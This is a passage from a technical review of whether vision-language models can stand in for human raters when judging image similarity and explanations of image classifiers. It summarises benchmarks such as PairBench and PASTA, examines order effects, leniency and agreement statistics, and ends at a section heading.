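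| Decide in which pair the two outlined regions are conceptually closer. | "Conceptually closer" is the wording of the human task. A more precise criterion, such as colour, would change the question. |
| For example, a cat's face and a cat's paws are different. | The human instructions used the same example. |
| Compare only what is visible inside the outlines. Ignore the background and the outlines themselves. | Two birds on similar branches, or two identical yellow lines, should not count as a match. |
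| Do not assume that two regions look alike because the animals or cars are of the same kind. | This discourages the model from recognising the class and skipping the comparison. |
| Answer "A" if the regions are close only in pair A, "B" if they are close only in pair B, "Both" if they are close in both pairs, and "None" if they are close in neither. | Without definitions, "Both" could mean two good matches or two equally bad ones. |
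| Reply with one of these four answers and nothing else. | Software can read the reply directly. An analyse-then-judge prompt would ask for a description of the regions first. |

Only the model gets the crop and the warnings about background and class. These additions may correct mistakes that the model makes and people don't. But if a shared background also influenced the human raters, telling the model to ignore it would lower its agreement with them. A researcher can measure how each addition affects agreement by running the prompt with and without it on human-labelled items, and then test the chosen version on different items.

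Researchers should also run each item a second time with the two pairs swapped, because order alone can change a verdict. When Ghiasvand and colleagues swapped the two images in pairs of dog photographs, Qwen3.8-27B's scores changed by an average of 0.87 points on the nine-point scale.

Every answer yields two labels, one for each pair. "A" means pair A is similar and pair B is not, while "None" means neither is. The researcher can calculate kappa between these labels and the human majority labels, and check whether the model accepts as large a share of the pairs as people do. The two labels from one answer are not independent, so 500 answers carry less information than 1,000 separate judgements would.

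## Do models and people see the same similarities?

A careful prompt helps little if the model and human raters see different similarities in the same pictures. Researchers have compared their similarity judgments on photographs of sandwiches, rocks and birds and on pictures of invented objects, without involving a classifier or explanation. A model that does poorly on these tests is unlikely to do well at comparing two outlined patches of plumage. Doing well on them is weaker evidence, because whole objects are easier to recognise than fragments.

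### PairBench: image pairs with known differences

In *PAIRBENCH*, Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for human ratings by making image pairs that differ in known ways. They took 500 photographs from each of two standard collections, COCO and a subset of ImageNet, and altered them in five ways: colour jitter (random changes in colour and brightness), rotation, blur, perspective shift and elastic distortion (warping). A third collection, WhatsUp, supplied captioned pictures that differ in the position of an object. The full set has about 70,000 pairs.

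The model scores the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10. Every original photograph appears in three kinds of pair:

- With a copy of itself at 95% of the size, the right answer is 10.
- With its altered version, the right answer is 10 if the prompt tells the model to ignore that alteration, and 8 if the prompt tells the model to take it into account.
- With an altered version of an unrelated picture, the right answer is 1.

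PairBench's abstract describes the first of its four measures as alignment with human annotations, but the researchers set the correct scores themselves, and nobody rated the pairs. People might not give a rotated photograph an 8, or score a blurred one the same as a rotated one. PairBench therefore tests whether a judge notices known differences and follows instructions about them. A replacement for human raters needs both abilities, but having them doesn't show that its ratings match human ones.

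*Alignment* is the normalised mutual information between the model's scores and the right answers, which measures how well the scores predict the answers. The size of the scores doesn't affect it, so a judge that always gave identical pairs a 7, altered pairs a 6 and unrelated pairs a 5 would have the highest possible alignment.

*Symmetry* is the share of pairs whose scores differ by at most one point when the order is swapped. *Smoothness* is the entropy of the scores, which measures how widely they spread over the scale. A judge that used only 1 and 10 would have low smoothness.

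*Controllability* compares alignment under the two instructions:

|*A*ₛ − *A*ᵢ| / √(*A*ₛ × *A*ᵢ)

Here *A*ₛ is the alignment when the model is prompted to be sensitive to the alteration, and *A*ᵢ is the alignment when it is prompted to ignore the alteration. The formula gives 0 for a perfectly balanced model, but Feizi and colleagues treat higher percentages as better. The formula gives about 8% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the COCO photographs, while the model's published overall figure is 85%, so the published numbers are probably 100% minus the formula's result. Either way, a model that did equally badly under both prompts would look highly controllable.

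Feizi and colleagues tested 23 models and highlighted the ten below, all from 2024.

| Model | Alignment (%) | Symmetry (%) | Smoothness | Controllability (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.55 | 93.19 | 1.34 | 74.54 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 55.05 | 95.21 | 1.42 | 70.42 |
| GPT-4o (November) | 53.95 | 91.53 | 1.54 | 72.77 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 52.60 | 88.72 | 1.17 | 88.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.28 | 89.07 | 1.59 | 85.48 |
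| InternVL2-8B | 48.13 | 74.63 | 1.32 | 82.27 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.27 | 84.45 | 1.63 | 87.63 |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.77 | 74.85 | 1.67 | 75.23 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 30.88 | 75.07 | 1.44 | 85.34 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 29.65 | 90.13 | 0.64 | 59.18 |

A different model leads each column. The symmetry figures for the InternVL models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5-vision are somewhat too high. These models accept an image only at the start of the prompt, so their image-caption pairs had just one possible order and counted as perfectly symmetric. Symmetry also means little by itself, because a model that gives almost every pair the same score will be symmetric even if it doesn't compare the items. Phi-3.5-vision illustrates this, with the lowest alignment and the least varied scores.

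When the prompt told Gemini-1.5-Pro to take the alteration into account, its alignment on COCO photographs was 90% for blur but 53% for colour jitter. The lower score for colour is a concern for bird images, where two matched regions may differ mainly in colour.

Feizi and colleagues also compared the VLMs with plain image encoders, scoring similarity by the cosine between embeddings. The encoders usually beat the open VLMs and roughly matched the commercial ones, except on colour jitter. They cost much less to run, and their scores never depend on the order of the two images. To make an encoder ignore rotation, the researchers averaged its embeddings of five randomly rotated copies of each picture, but there is no equivalent way to make it follow an instruction like "compare only the bills".

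### When the order of two pictures decides the score

In one of the PairBench errors, Pixtral-12B scored the similarity of two unrelated photographs. One shows a group of people sitting on rocks with birds nearby, and the other shows a person in the mountains holding out a hand to a bird. The prompt included an instruction to ignore rotation, and the right score was 1. Pixtral gave the pair an 8 in one order, with the explanation that both scenes show people interacting with birds in nature. In the other order it gave a 2, and its explanation described the scenes as completely different.

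A sensible person could give either explanation, since one is about the theme and the other about the pictures themselves. But the order of the photographs determined which criterion Pixtral used. A judge deciding whether two regions are "conceptually closer" has to choose between the same criteria.

Gemini-1.5-Pro made a different kind of error when comparing a photograph of a sandwich with a copy that had a strong purple tint. It gave the pair a 10 when the normal photograph came first. When the tinted one came first, it mistook the sandwich for a mould, possibly for dental work, and gave the pair a 1. GPT-4o's scores for a tinted sandwich were 8 and 3. The order may matter because many language models process their input in sequence, so the first picture can affect how they interpret the second, but the second can't affect how they interpret the first.

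Better models are not reliably more symmetric. Across the 23 models, scores on MMMU, a broad test of image understanding, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with alignment but only 0.35 with symmetry. Progress since 2024 has probably raised alignment well above the figures in the table, but it has not removed order effects. Ghiasvand and colleagues still measured such shifts in Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model.

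### Do models use the same visual dimensions as people?

PairBench has no human ratings, but *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) compares VLMs' similarity ratings with people's. The study used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 for each of 30 geological types. Several VLMs rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 possible pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, and the human ratings came from earlier research.

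Sanders and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's similarity ratings into an eight-dimensional map, where similar rocks lie close together. They then rotated, shifted and stretched each map to fit human data on the same rocks as closely as possible, a method called Procrustes analysis. Seven of the human dimensions were properties people had rated directly, and the eighth came from a map of human similarity ratings. The table gives the correlation between model and human positions on each dimension. ResNet-50 is an ordinary image classifier included for comparison, and its similarities come from distances between embeddings.

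| Dimension | GPT-4o (2024) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Organisation (orderly or irregular pattern) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Strength of colour | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Rough or smooth texture | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
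| Eighth dimension, possibly shape | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o's low figure for hue rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave its map ten dimensions, so its ratings did contain information about hue. The VLMs evidently respond to many of the properties that people notice in rocks.

This does not mean that models and people give the same ratings, because stretching the map removes differences in how much each property counts. Suppose two raters both notice lightness and grain size, but one cares mostly about lightness and the other about grain. They will disagree about a pair of pale rocks with different grain, yet their maps can match perfectly after stretching. For individual pairs, human and model ratings correlated only modestly for every model. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to noise, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings and averages over whole rock types matched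 well. Errors on single pairs might be acceptable in a study that reports only average similarity for each explanation method, provided that they don't favour one method.

The map also doesn't show how high or low the scores are overall. GPT-4o gave lower ratings than people did. The researchers wrote a second prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale, which spread its ratings more widely but didn't make their distribution human-like. The ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.92, and their maps were almost identical because this form of scaling uses only the rank order of the ratings. But with a fixed cut-off for "similar", the share of pairs counted as similar could be quite different for the two prompts.

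Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how people sort 120 rocks into ten types. They fed each map into a standard model of categorisation, in which people assign an item to the type whose remembered examples it most resembles. The map from GPT-4o's ratings explained 89.1% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 83.5% for the map from human similarity ratings. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are a less noisy version of human ones, which is plausible given how few human ratings each pair had. But GPT-4o may also have recognised some rock types and rated rocks of the same type as more alike, which would help to predict the sorting without capturing how the rocks look to people. GPT-4o's advantage almost vanished (92.7% against 92.1%) once the researchers added five more rated properties and let the weight of every dimension vary. The map from Qwen2.5-VL-72B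 explained only 75.7% of the variation, even though that VLM had the best average match to the human dimensions.

### Where people stop accepting a match

*Would you still call this Dax?* examined how far an object can change before people reject the match. It used generated pictures of 90 objects. A third were familiar things such as chairs, a third were combinations such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and a third were entirely invented. An image generator or simple filters then altered each object in up to 20 increasing steps, for example by removing parts, deforming the shape or changing the texture.

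The 30 human raters saw each original next to an altered version and were asked whether both objects could share a made-up name. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 2,400 ratings of 800 pairs. Five VLMs answered the same question. Sharing a name isn't quite the same as looking similar. A chair without its back looks different, but many people would still call it a chair.

The rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 8B to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini, with Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) at 0.91. These correlations are high partly because they compare 56 averages, one for each combination of seven kinds of alteration and eight levels of severity. Averaging removes much of the disagreement about individual pairs, and the broad range of alterations makes the order easier to get right. For shape deformation alone, which has eight averages, the correlation was 0.72 for GPT-4o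 mini and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models were also far more lenient than people. By the tenth step of part removal or shape deformation, the average human rating had dropped below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. If every rating above the midpoint of 4 counted as a match, people would reject most of these pairs, but most models would accept many of them. People were also stricter with unfamiliar objects. By the last step, they rated invented objects about two points lower than familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same.

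A follow-up test with Qwen2-VL 7B (2024) used 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. The model's most common answer was 3, a mild disagreement, but it gave 30% of the pairs a 6, which means "agree". The human participants had each seen five pairs of unrelated images as attention checks, and all of them answered "disagree" or "strongly disagree" every time. Qwen2-VL 7B is a small, superseded model, so the 30% is weak evidence about current judges. The test is easy to run, though, and it can reveal a fault that a correlation calculated only on related pairs would not show.

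### The same species or the same look?

Raters of prototype explanations often compare birds, and VLMs have become good at telling whether two photographs show the same species. *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,000 pairs of photographs from CUB, the bird dataset on which ProtoPNet was tested. Half the pairs showed the same species, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o answered 91.7% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 84.1% and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 3B 84.0%.

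In a harder version, the models were given a reference photograph and three others, and had to count how many of the three matched it. The four possible answers were equally common, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o still scored 86.0%, but Qwen2.5-VL 3B fell to 37.4%. Qwen's score on simple pairs therefore overstated its ability to compare several birds at once, which it needs for a prompt containing four photographs and four crops.

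Marsili and colleagues attribute such weaknesses partly to training data that requires models to tell a cat from a dog but seldom to make finer distinctions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on TWIN, a set of 561,000 questions about whether two photographs show the same household object, such as one particular vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it only for a correct yes or no. This practice in close comparison evidently carried over to other subjects, since accuracy on bird pairs rose to 92.5%, and on the harder version to 57.7%, although TWIN contains no birds.

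All these answers were scored against species labels, which can conflict with appearance. A male and female of one species may look quite different, while two species of sparrow may look nearly the same to anyone but a birdwatcher. A model that recognises a clay-colored sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow might call their heads dissimilar when most crowdworkers would call them alike. A model that recognises species better could therefore agree less with the people whose ratings it is supposed to reproduce.

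### Models that agree with one another

People don't always agree on similarity either, especially when they have to choose between two pairs. *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) showed 115 people two pairs of words or pictures at a time and asked which pair was more similar in meaning, without allowing ties. On the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, they disagreed 76 times (kappa 0.06). The researchers had paired the underlying words at random, so in many comparisons neither pair can have had much in common. Five embedding models, which were not prompted judges, matched the majority choice on about 59% to 64% of the picture comparisons. Because the human answers were so inconsistent, a low score doesn't show much about the models.

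A tie option lets people report no clear difference, but model judges may rarely use it. In the comparison of cultural values in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the majority of VLM judges answered "About the same" for only 5 of the 60 image pairs, while the majority of human raters did so for 30. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, all 2026 models. The table shows how well they agreed with one another and with the three human raters.

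| Comparison | Same answer (%) | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One VLM with another | 74 | 0.55 |
| One person with another | 54 | 0.30 |
| Gemini with the human majority | 50 | 0.30 |
| Muse with the human majority | 37 | 0.14 |
| Luna with the human majority | 37 | 0.12 |
| VLM majority with the human majority | 38 | 0.15 |

The VLM majority agreed with the human majority on 23 of the 60 pairs (38%). Both picked the same image on 22 of these pairs and called a tie on the other. People saw a difference in four of the five pairs that the VLMs called ties, so the VLMs were not just using the tie option less often than people. Position bias is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because each VLM judged every pair in both orders and its answer counted only if it stayed the same.

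The VLMs agreed with one another much more than people did, which someone who had only the models' answers could easily have mistaken for a sign of quality. Agreement between raters shows only that they apply similar criteria. Three judges that always chose the image with more people in it would have a kappa of 1, whatever the question. VLMs are likely to share criteria because their developers use similar designs and overlapping training data. All three also receive the same prompt and may interpret it the same way, for instance as a demand to find some difference.

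For the same reason, a majority vote doesn't help much. Voting removes errors that the judges make independently but keeps the ones they share. The VLM majority had a kappa of 0.15 with people, half of what Gemini achieved alone. Human agreement was only 0.30, so no judge could have scored very high. But the shortage of ties is too large to be explained by noisy human answers.

### What a reluctance to call ties would do to "Both" and "None"

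In Davoodi and colleagues' similarity task, judges can answer "Both" or "None" instead of choosing one pair. A judge that rarely gives those answers will nearly always accept one pair and reject the other, so the share of pairs it accepts moves towards 50% regardless of how good the matches are.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose people judge 100 comparisons, each containing two pairs. They answer "None" 40 times, "Both" 12 times and pick one pair 48 times. They accept 24 + 48 = 72 of the 200 pairs, or 36%, close to the average in the real study. Now suppose a model makes the same choice as people in all 48 cases where they picked one pair, but declines to choose between the pairs about a sixth as often as they do, as in the study of cultural values. It answers "None" 7 times, "Both" twice and picks one pair 91 times. It accepts 4 + 91 = 95 pairs, or 47.5%.

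The model's labels match the human ones for 157 of the 200 pairs (78.5%), with a kappa of about 0.56, which many researchers would consider respectable. However, the model's acceptance rate is 11.5 points higher than the human rate, a difference about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the seven methods that Davoodi and colleagues compared. The error would also vary by method. When neither match is convincing, a judge that has to pick will choose the less bad one, so methods that usually beat their rivals would gain the most, and the results would move back towards those of the forced choice.

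Nobody has shown that VLMs avoid "Both" and "None" in this way. Comparing how strongly two images express a value is vaguer than comparing two bird heads, and "None" has a clearer meaning than "About the same". In the cultural-values study, the same three VLMs also checked whether an image contained visible evidence for a value. Their majority vote agreed with the human majority vote with a kappa of 0.65, so VLMs may be better at answering a yes-or-no question about one image than at comparing how strongly two images express a value.

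Even there, the VLMs and people said yes at different rates. People found support for a value in 286 of 720 judgements, and the VLMs did in 202. The VLMs were too strict on this task, as GPT-4o was with the rocks, while the models that rated invented objects were too lenient. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's leniency on one task and subtract it from the results of another.

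## Do models rate explanations of image classifiers as people do?

Similarity tests are indirect evidence because nobody rates an explanation in them. A direct test gives people and a model judge the same explanations and questions. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on written explanations in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. PASTA covers heatmaps and lists of concepts, with a large collection of human ratings and a score trained to predict them.

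### Nine ratings of written explanations

The classifiers in the study by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues were themselves VLMs: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each received one or five labelled photographs for each of two to four classes, then classified a new photograph and explained its choice. The photographs showed everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. The explanation took one of four forms:

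- a short paragraph;
- a list of visible features;
- a set of if-then rules, with a note of which rule the photograph satisfied;
- axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining classes by their properties.

So the raters read a text and checked it against a photograph, rather than rating a heatmap or a prototype. This is closer to language models' usual tasks than comparing two patches of plumage. The ratings also measure only plausibility, since the explanation a VLM gives for its choice may not match what it computed.

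The judge was gpt-5-thinking-mini, a 2025 model. Its input was the new photograph, the possible classes, the classifier's full output and a scoring guide, and it returned nine scores from 1 to 5 in a single reply. The prompt included an instruction to rate the explanation regardless of whether the classification was right. Three researchers then used the same guide to score 192 of the 4,608 explanations, with two of them scoring each explanation. The table compares the judge's scores with the average of the two human scores.

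| What the raters scored | Rank correlation with people | Average difference from people (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textual groundedness: mentions every important concept in the photograph | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensibility: easy for a non-expert to read | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Instruction following: keeps to the required format | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Local discriminativeness: names features that separate the chosen class from the other options | 0.66 | 0.87 |
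| Logical coherence: builds a valid argument | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Specificity: gives precise details | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Conciseness: contains nothing superfluous | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Freedom from hallucination: claims only what is visible | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Concept counting: gets the number of things right | 0.23 | 0.87 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues count a correlation of 0.60 or more as substantial agreement, and six of the nine ratings reach that threshold. They took it from a scale that statisticians devised for kappa, so it is a convention that has not been tested for rank correlations.

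The judge agreed less well with people on conciseness, freedom from hallucination and concept counting. The researchers attribute the first two results to a ceiling effect, because most explanations scored close to 5 and left little to rank. This is convincing for conciseness, where the judge's average was between 4.81 and 4.97 for every format and differed from people's by only a fifth of a point.

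Average agreement with people is less reassuring for hallucinations, because the purpose of rating them is to find the few explanations that describe something absent from the photograph. A judge that gave every explanation a 5 would also be close to people on average, but it would find none of these. The correlation of 0.38 suggests that the judge and the researchers often marked down different explanations. This correlation is hard to interpret because ratings cluster near the top of the scale, but it doesn't show that the judge can detect hallucinations.

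Concept counting covers mistakes such as giving a flower five petals when the photograph shows six. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues report that even the human raters struggled to apply this measure consistently. Models apply it inconsistently too. When a second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking (2025), scored 3,504 of the explanations, its counting scores correlated at only 0.17 with those of gpt-5-thinking-mini, the lowest correlation for any of the nine ratings.

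### No figure for agreement between the human raters

The study doesn't report how well the three researchers agreed with one another, which is the usual benchmark for a model judge. A correlation of 0.66 could be as high as the researchers' disagreement allows, or well below that limit.

The researchers left the figure out because they had sorted the explanations by format before dividing them up, so each pair of raters saw a different mix of formats. They also found that one rater gave higher scores than the others on all nine measures, while the judge's scores were close to those of the other two. They therefore attribute the large average differences for groundedness and discriminativeness to that rater and not to the judge. They may be right, but the two stricter raters aren't necessarily more accurate than the lenient one. Because the formats were divided unevenly, the lenient rater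 also raised the human averages for some formats more than others, so we can't recover a clean human ranking of the four formats from this sample.

### How much of the agreement comes from easy cases?

Some of the agreement is probably due to how bad the description-logic axioms were, since malformed logic is plainly harder to follow than a sentence about petals. The judge gave the axioms an average of 2.97 for logical coherence, against 4.72 to 4.89 for the other formats. The axioms also scored lower on instruction following (3.05 against 4.43 to 4.82) and groundedness (2.31 against 3.62 to 3.70).

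Differences between formats alone could produce a substantial overall correlation. Of the 192 explanations, 48 were axioms. Suppose people and the judge both ranked all 48 below the other 144, but their rankings within each group were unrelated. The overall rank correlation would still be about 0.56. A result of 0.62 or even 0.74 across all formats is therefore compatible with fairly weak agreement about explanations in the same format. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues don't give separate correlations for each format, which would show how strong that agreement is.

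Agreement on local discriminativeness is harder to explain this way, because axioms averaged 3.10 and the other formats 3.62 to 3.91. But whether the prediction was correct gave another easy cue. To get enough weak explanations, the researchers included at least one misclassified photograph for each combination of format, model and dataset that had any, which was 50 of the 64. At least 26% of the sample therefore came from wrong classifications, compared with about 7% of all the classifications in the study. The human raters saw a green border around a correct prediction and a red one around a wrong prediction. The judge saw no border, but it could often recognise the flower or dog for itself. If both gave low scores to features supporting a wrong class, they would agree without having examined the features closely. Including errors was sensible, but the correlation would probably be lower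 for an ordinary mix of explanations.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also propose a more forgiving measure, which gives 1 when the judge and a person choose the same score, 0.75 when they are one point apart and 0 otherwise. It doesn't correct for chance, so it is highest where nearly everything scores 5. Conciseness gets 0.92 despite its mediocre correlation. Discriminativeness gets 0.64, which means the judge and the human rater differed by at least two points in somewhere between 15% and 36% of cases. That is a lot of disagreement on a five-point scale, and the study's main conclusions depend on this rating.

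### What changed when the judge saw the labelled examples

Unlike the judge, the human raters could open the labelled photographs that the classifier had received. Nobody can check a claim such as "broader petals than the other examples" without seeing the other examples. To measure the effect, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking score the same explanations with and without the labelled photographs.

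The average score for local discriminativeness shifted by only 0.05 points, and scores given with and without the extra photographs had a rank correlation of 0.63. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the judge's general knowledge of subjects such as flowers and pets is enough for this rating. The small shift in the average supports this conclusion, but the correlation is weaker support, since it would be 1 if the judge scored consistently and its scores did not depend on the extra photographs.

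The photographs may not have caused the change in scores, though. Conciseness and instruction following depend on the text alone, yet their correlations between the two conditions were just 0.32 and 0.34. This is partly because scores bunched near 5, but the judge also seems to have scored the same text inconsistently. Running it twice with identical inputs would have shown how much. Without that test, it's unclear whether the missing photographs, as the researchers believe, or the same inconsistency lowered the correlations for groundedness (0.56) and hallucination (0.43). The experiment also had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether seeing the examples brings a judge's scores closer to people's.

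Without the labelled photographs, Qwen failed to return usable scores for about half of the axiom explanations, mostly because it reached its output limit while reasoning about the logic. Explanations that are hard to score can therefore be missing from the results, and those that remain are likely to be simpler. The choice of judge also affected the scores. For discriminativeness, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave scores 0.42 points lower on average than Qwen with the labelled photographs, a larger difference than the 0.29 points between the best and worst of the three formats other than axioms. Scores from different judges should therefore not be mixed in one comparison.

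### Human ratings of heatmaps and concept lists

For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of the kinds of explanation researchers usually give for image classifiers. Their PASTA dataset covers 20 explanation methods, 14 that produce heatmaps and 6 that list concepts, such as "wheel" and "headlight" for a car. They applied these methods to seven classifiers, in 46 combinations of method and classifier. The 1,000 photographs came from four collections: indoor scenes; common objects and animals; cats, dogs and cars; and monuments.

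After training, 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, rated about 21,100 explanations, with weekly meetings to clear up confusion. Five of them answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale, for 633,000 ratings in all.

To predict these ratings, the researchers used the encoders of CLIP and similar models, such as SigLIP. The PASTA-score works as follows:

1. For a heatmap, the image encoder computes an embedding of the photograph with the heatmap laid over it. For a concept explanation, the text encoder computes an embedding of the 15 most important concepts, written out in order.
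2. Software appends the predicted class.
3. A small network, trained on the human ratings, converts the result into a predicted rating.

The target for each question was the most common of the five human ratings. The score differs from a model judge because it needs thousands of human ratings before it can work, and nobody asks the model a question. Kazmierczak and colleagues did not compare it with a prompted VLM. Their results show how much of people's opinion can be predicted from a picture's embedding and how consistent that opinion is.

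The table gives rank correlations for the version built on SigLIP, a 2023 encoder. The last column shows how well one randomly chosen rater matched the most common rating.

| Question, in shortened form | Trained score | One person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this how I would explain the predicted class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
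| Would people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The trained score did much worse than a person on every question, although the human figures are somewhat too high because each person's rating is compared with a most common rating that includes their own vote. If five people picked ratings at random, each would match the most common one about 46% of the time instead of 20%. Leaving out the person's own vote would be fairer and would narrow the gap, but it is unlikely to close it.

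To explain the results on the two questions about changed images, the researchers suggest that the ratings were more subjective and less varied. Subjectivity doesn't account well for the result on slight changes, because people agreed on that question as much as on any other. A simpler reason is that people saw the explanation before and after the change, while the score, as the researchers describe it, receives only one explanation and so couldn't measure a difference. A prompted VLM given both pictures wouldn't have this limitation.

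The results for ease of understanding also differ sharply from those of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues, whose judge reached 0.73 on comprehensibility. Their raters scored the readability of texts, a quarter of which were in formal logic, while people in PASTA judged whether a coloured overlay on a photograph made sense. The two results also come from different kinds of model, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the material. But a judge's success at rating "comprehensibility" in one study can't be assumed to carry over to another that uses the same term.

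### What the score had learned

Removing the predicted class from the input barely changed the PASTA-score's correlation on the first question, which went from 0.501 to 0.497. This is odd because the question asks whether the explanation suits the predicted class. The label may have added little because the photograph usually shows the class anyway. But the score may also have learned the general look of popular heatmaps, such as their size and smoothness, and depend little on whether they highlight the right thing.

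An attempt to improve heatmaps using predicted ratings supports the same conclusion. RISE, a heatmap method, hides random parts of a photograph and records how the classifier's answer changes. Kazmierczak and colleagues altered it to prefer heatmaps with a high predicted rating. For one photograph of a home or hotel, relying entirely on the predicted rating raised it from 4.13 to 4.32, but a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap began to mark some areas without good reason and omit others. The researchers also noticed that large heatmaps received high predicted ratings. In their other example, a Renaissance building, faithfulness hardly changed. They did not ask people to rate the new heatmaps, so it's unknown whether people would rate them higher.

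Imitating people better would not have prevented the loss of faithfulness, because human ratings barely correlate with it. Across four measures of faithfulness, the rank correlation with people's answers to "Can the explanation be trusted?" was between −0.04 and 0.08. People gave each method nearly the same average rating on this question as on whether they would have explained the class that way, so they apparently trusted explanations that matched their own. A judge that reproduced their trust ratings perfectly would therefore be measuring plausibility.

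### Reporting what is in a picture

Researchers who study image generators often use VLMs for the narrower job of reporting what a picture contains. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, used MiniGPT-v2, a 2023 model, to detect concepts in generated images. The model answered fixed questions about each image, such as "What is the person wearing?", and software counted how often each concept appeared. Shukla compared images generated from a prompt with images generated from an altered version of it, for example with a different gender, to find biases. This comparison did not involve a classifier or an explanation of one.

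The comparison adds up the smaller of the two counts for each concept and divides by the sum of the larger counts. If the model misses a fifth of the occurrences of every concept in both sets, both sums shrink by a fifth and the result stays the same. But if it misses glasses on women more often than on men, the result changes, and the model's uneven errors look like a bias in the image generator.

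The VLM in *DifFRACT* mostly matched individual annotators as well as they matched one another, but it reported that reflections had vanished in only 16 of 85 images, while the single annotator for this task reported 44. The two could have agreed on at most 67% of the images, with a kappa of about 0.36. With only one annotator, we can't tell how much another person would have differed. But using the VLM instead of the annotator would have lowered the edit's reported success rate from 52% to 19%.

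Prototype and concept explanations often depend on visual details, such as whether a stripe is present in both regions. If a model agrees with people about one such detail, that is evidence of how well it judges that detail and perhaps similar ones, but only weak evidence of how well it judges visual details in general.

### Do rankings of methods survive disagreement about single items?

Most studies of explanations are done to find the best method, and a judge can make many mistakes about single explanations and still serve that purpose. In PASTA, the SigLIP version of the score was typically off by about one point on the question about explaining the predicted class. Each of the 46 combinations of method and classifier had roughly 460 rated explanations. If the errors were independent, the error in a combination's average would be about 1/√460, or 0.05 points. The human averages ran from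 2.00 to 3.50, so the broad order would stay the same and only combinations with close averages would change places.

Averaging over more explanations cancels out the score's errors only if those errors are independent. If the score overrates large heatmaps, it will overrate every explanation from a method that produces them, however many are collected. A correlation across single explanations doesn't show whether errors are independent or shared in this way, so two judges with the same correlation of 0.50 could differ widely, with one ranking the methods almost perfectly and the other ranking them badly wrong.

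In a small test, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared how their PASTA-score and an older automatic measure ranked three explanation methods. The older measure estimates how far a heatmap is from the one a person would draw. Both ranked guided backpropagation last. The older measure put RISE clearly ahead of GradCAM, while the PASTA-score put GradCAM slightly ahead, at 3.15 to 3.11. The researchers call the rankings consistent, but the two measures agree only on last place. Both measures are automatic, so even identical rankings would not have proved much about how people judge explanations.

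They also used the score where nobody had collected human ratings. It predicted that heatmaps based on a classifier's internal activations would look worse to people for larger versions of CLIP than for smaller ones. The larger versions did produce stray marks in the background, so people may well agree. But in this sort of comparison, a bias in the score towards one style of heatmap would be easy to mistake for a finding.

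The human ranking is also less solid than it looks. FullGrad, a heatmap method, had the highest average rating when applied to the network ResNet50 (3.50) but one of the lower ones when applied to ViT-B (2.28), so a ranking of methods holds only for a particular classifier. Kazmierczak and colleagues also report that people preferred heatmaps to concept explanations. But on the question about explaining the predicted class, a simple average over their published results is 2.83 for the heatmap combinations and 2.84 for the concept ones, so a model judge that failed to reproduce the reported preference might not be wrong.

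In the study of written explanations, a full set of human ratings would probably confirm the judge's finding that axioms were the worst format, because the gaps were large on most measures. The judge also rated if-then rules above lists and paragraphs on discriminativeness, but this result is less certain. The gaps were only 0.2 to 0.3 points, and a judge that scores rules slightly higher than people do could have produced them. The methods in the human study of prototype similarity also scored close together. To trust a judge's ranking of methods like those, a researcher would need human ratings of enough explanations from each method to check that the judge doesn't overrate one method relative to another.

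## Does analysing the images first give better verdicts than a single step?

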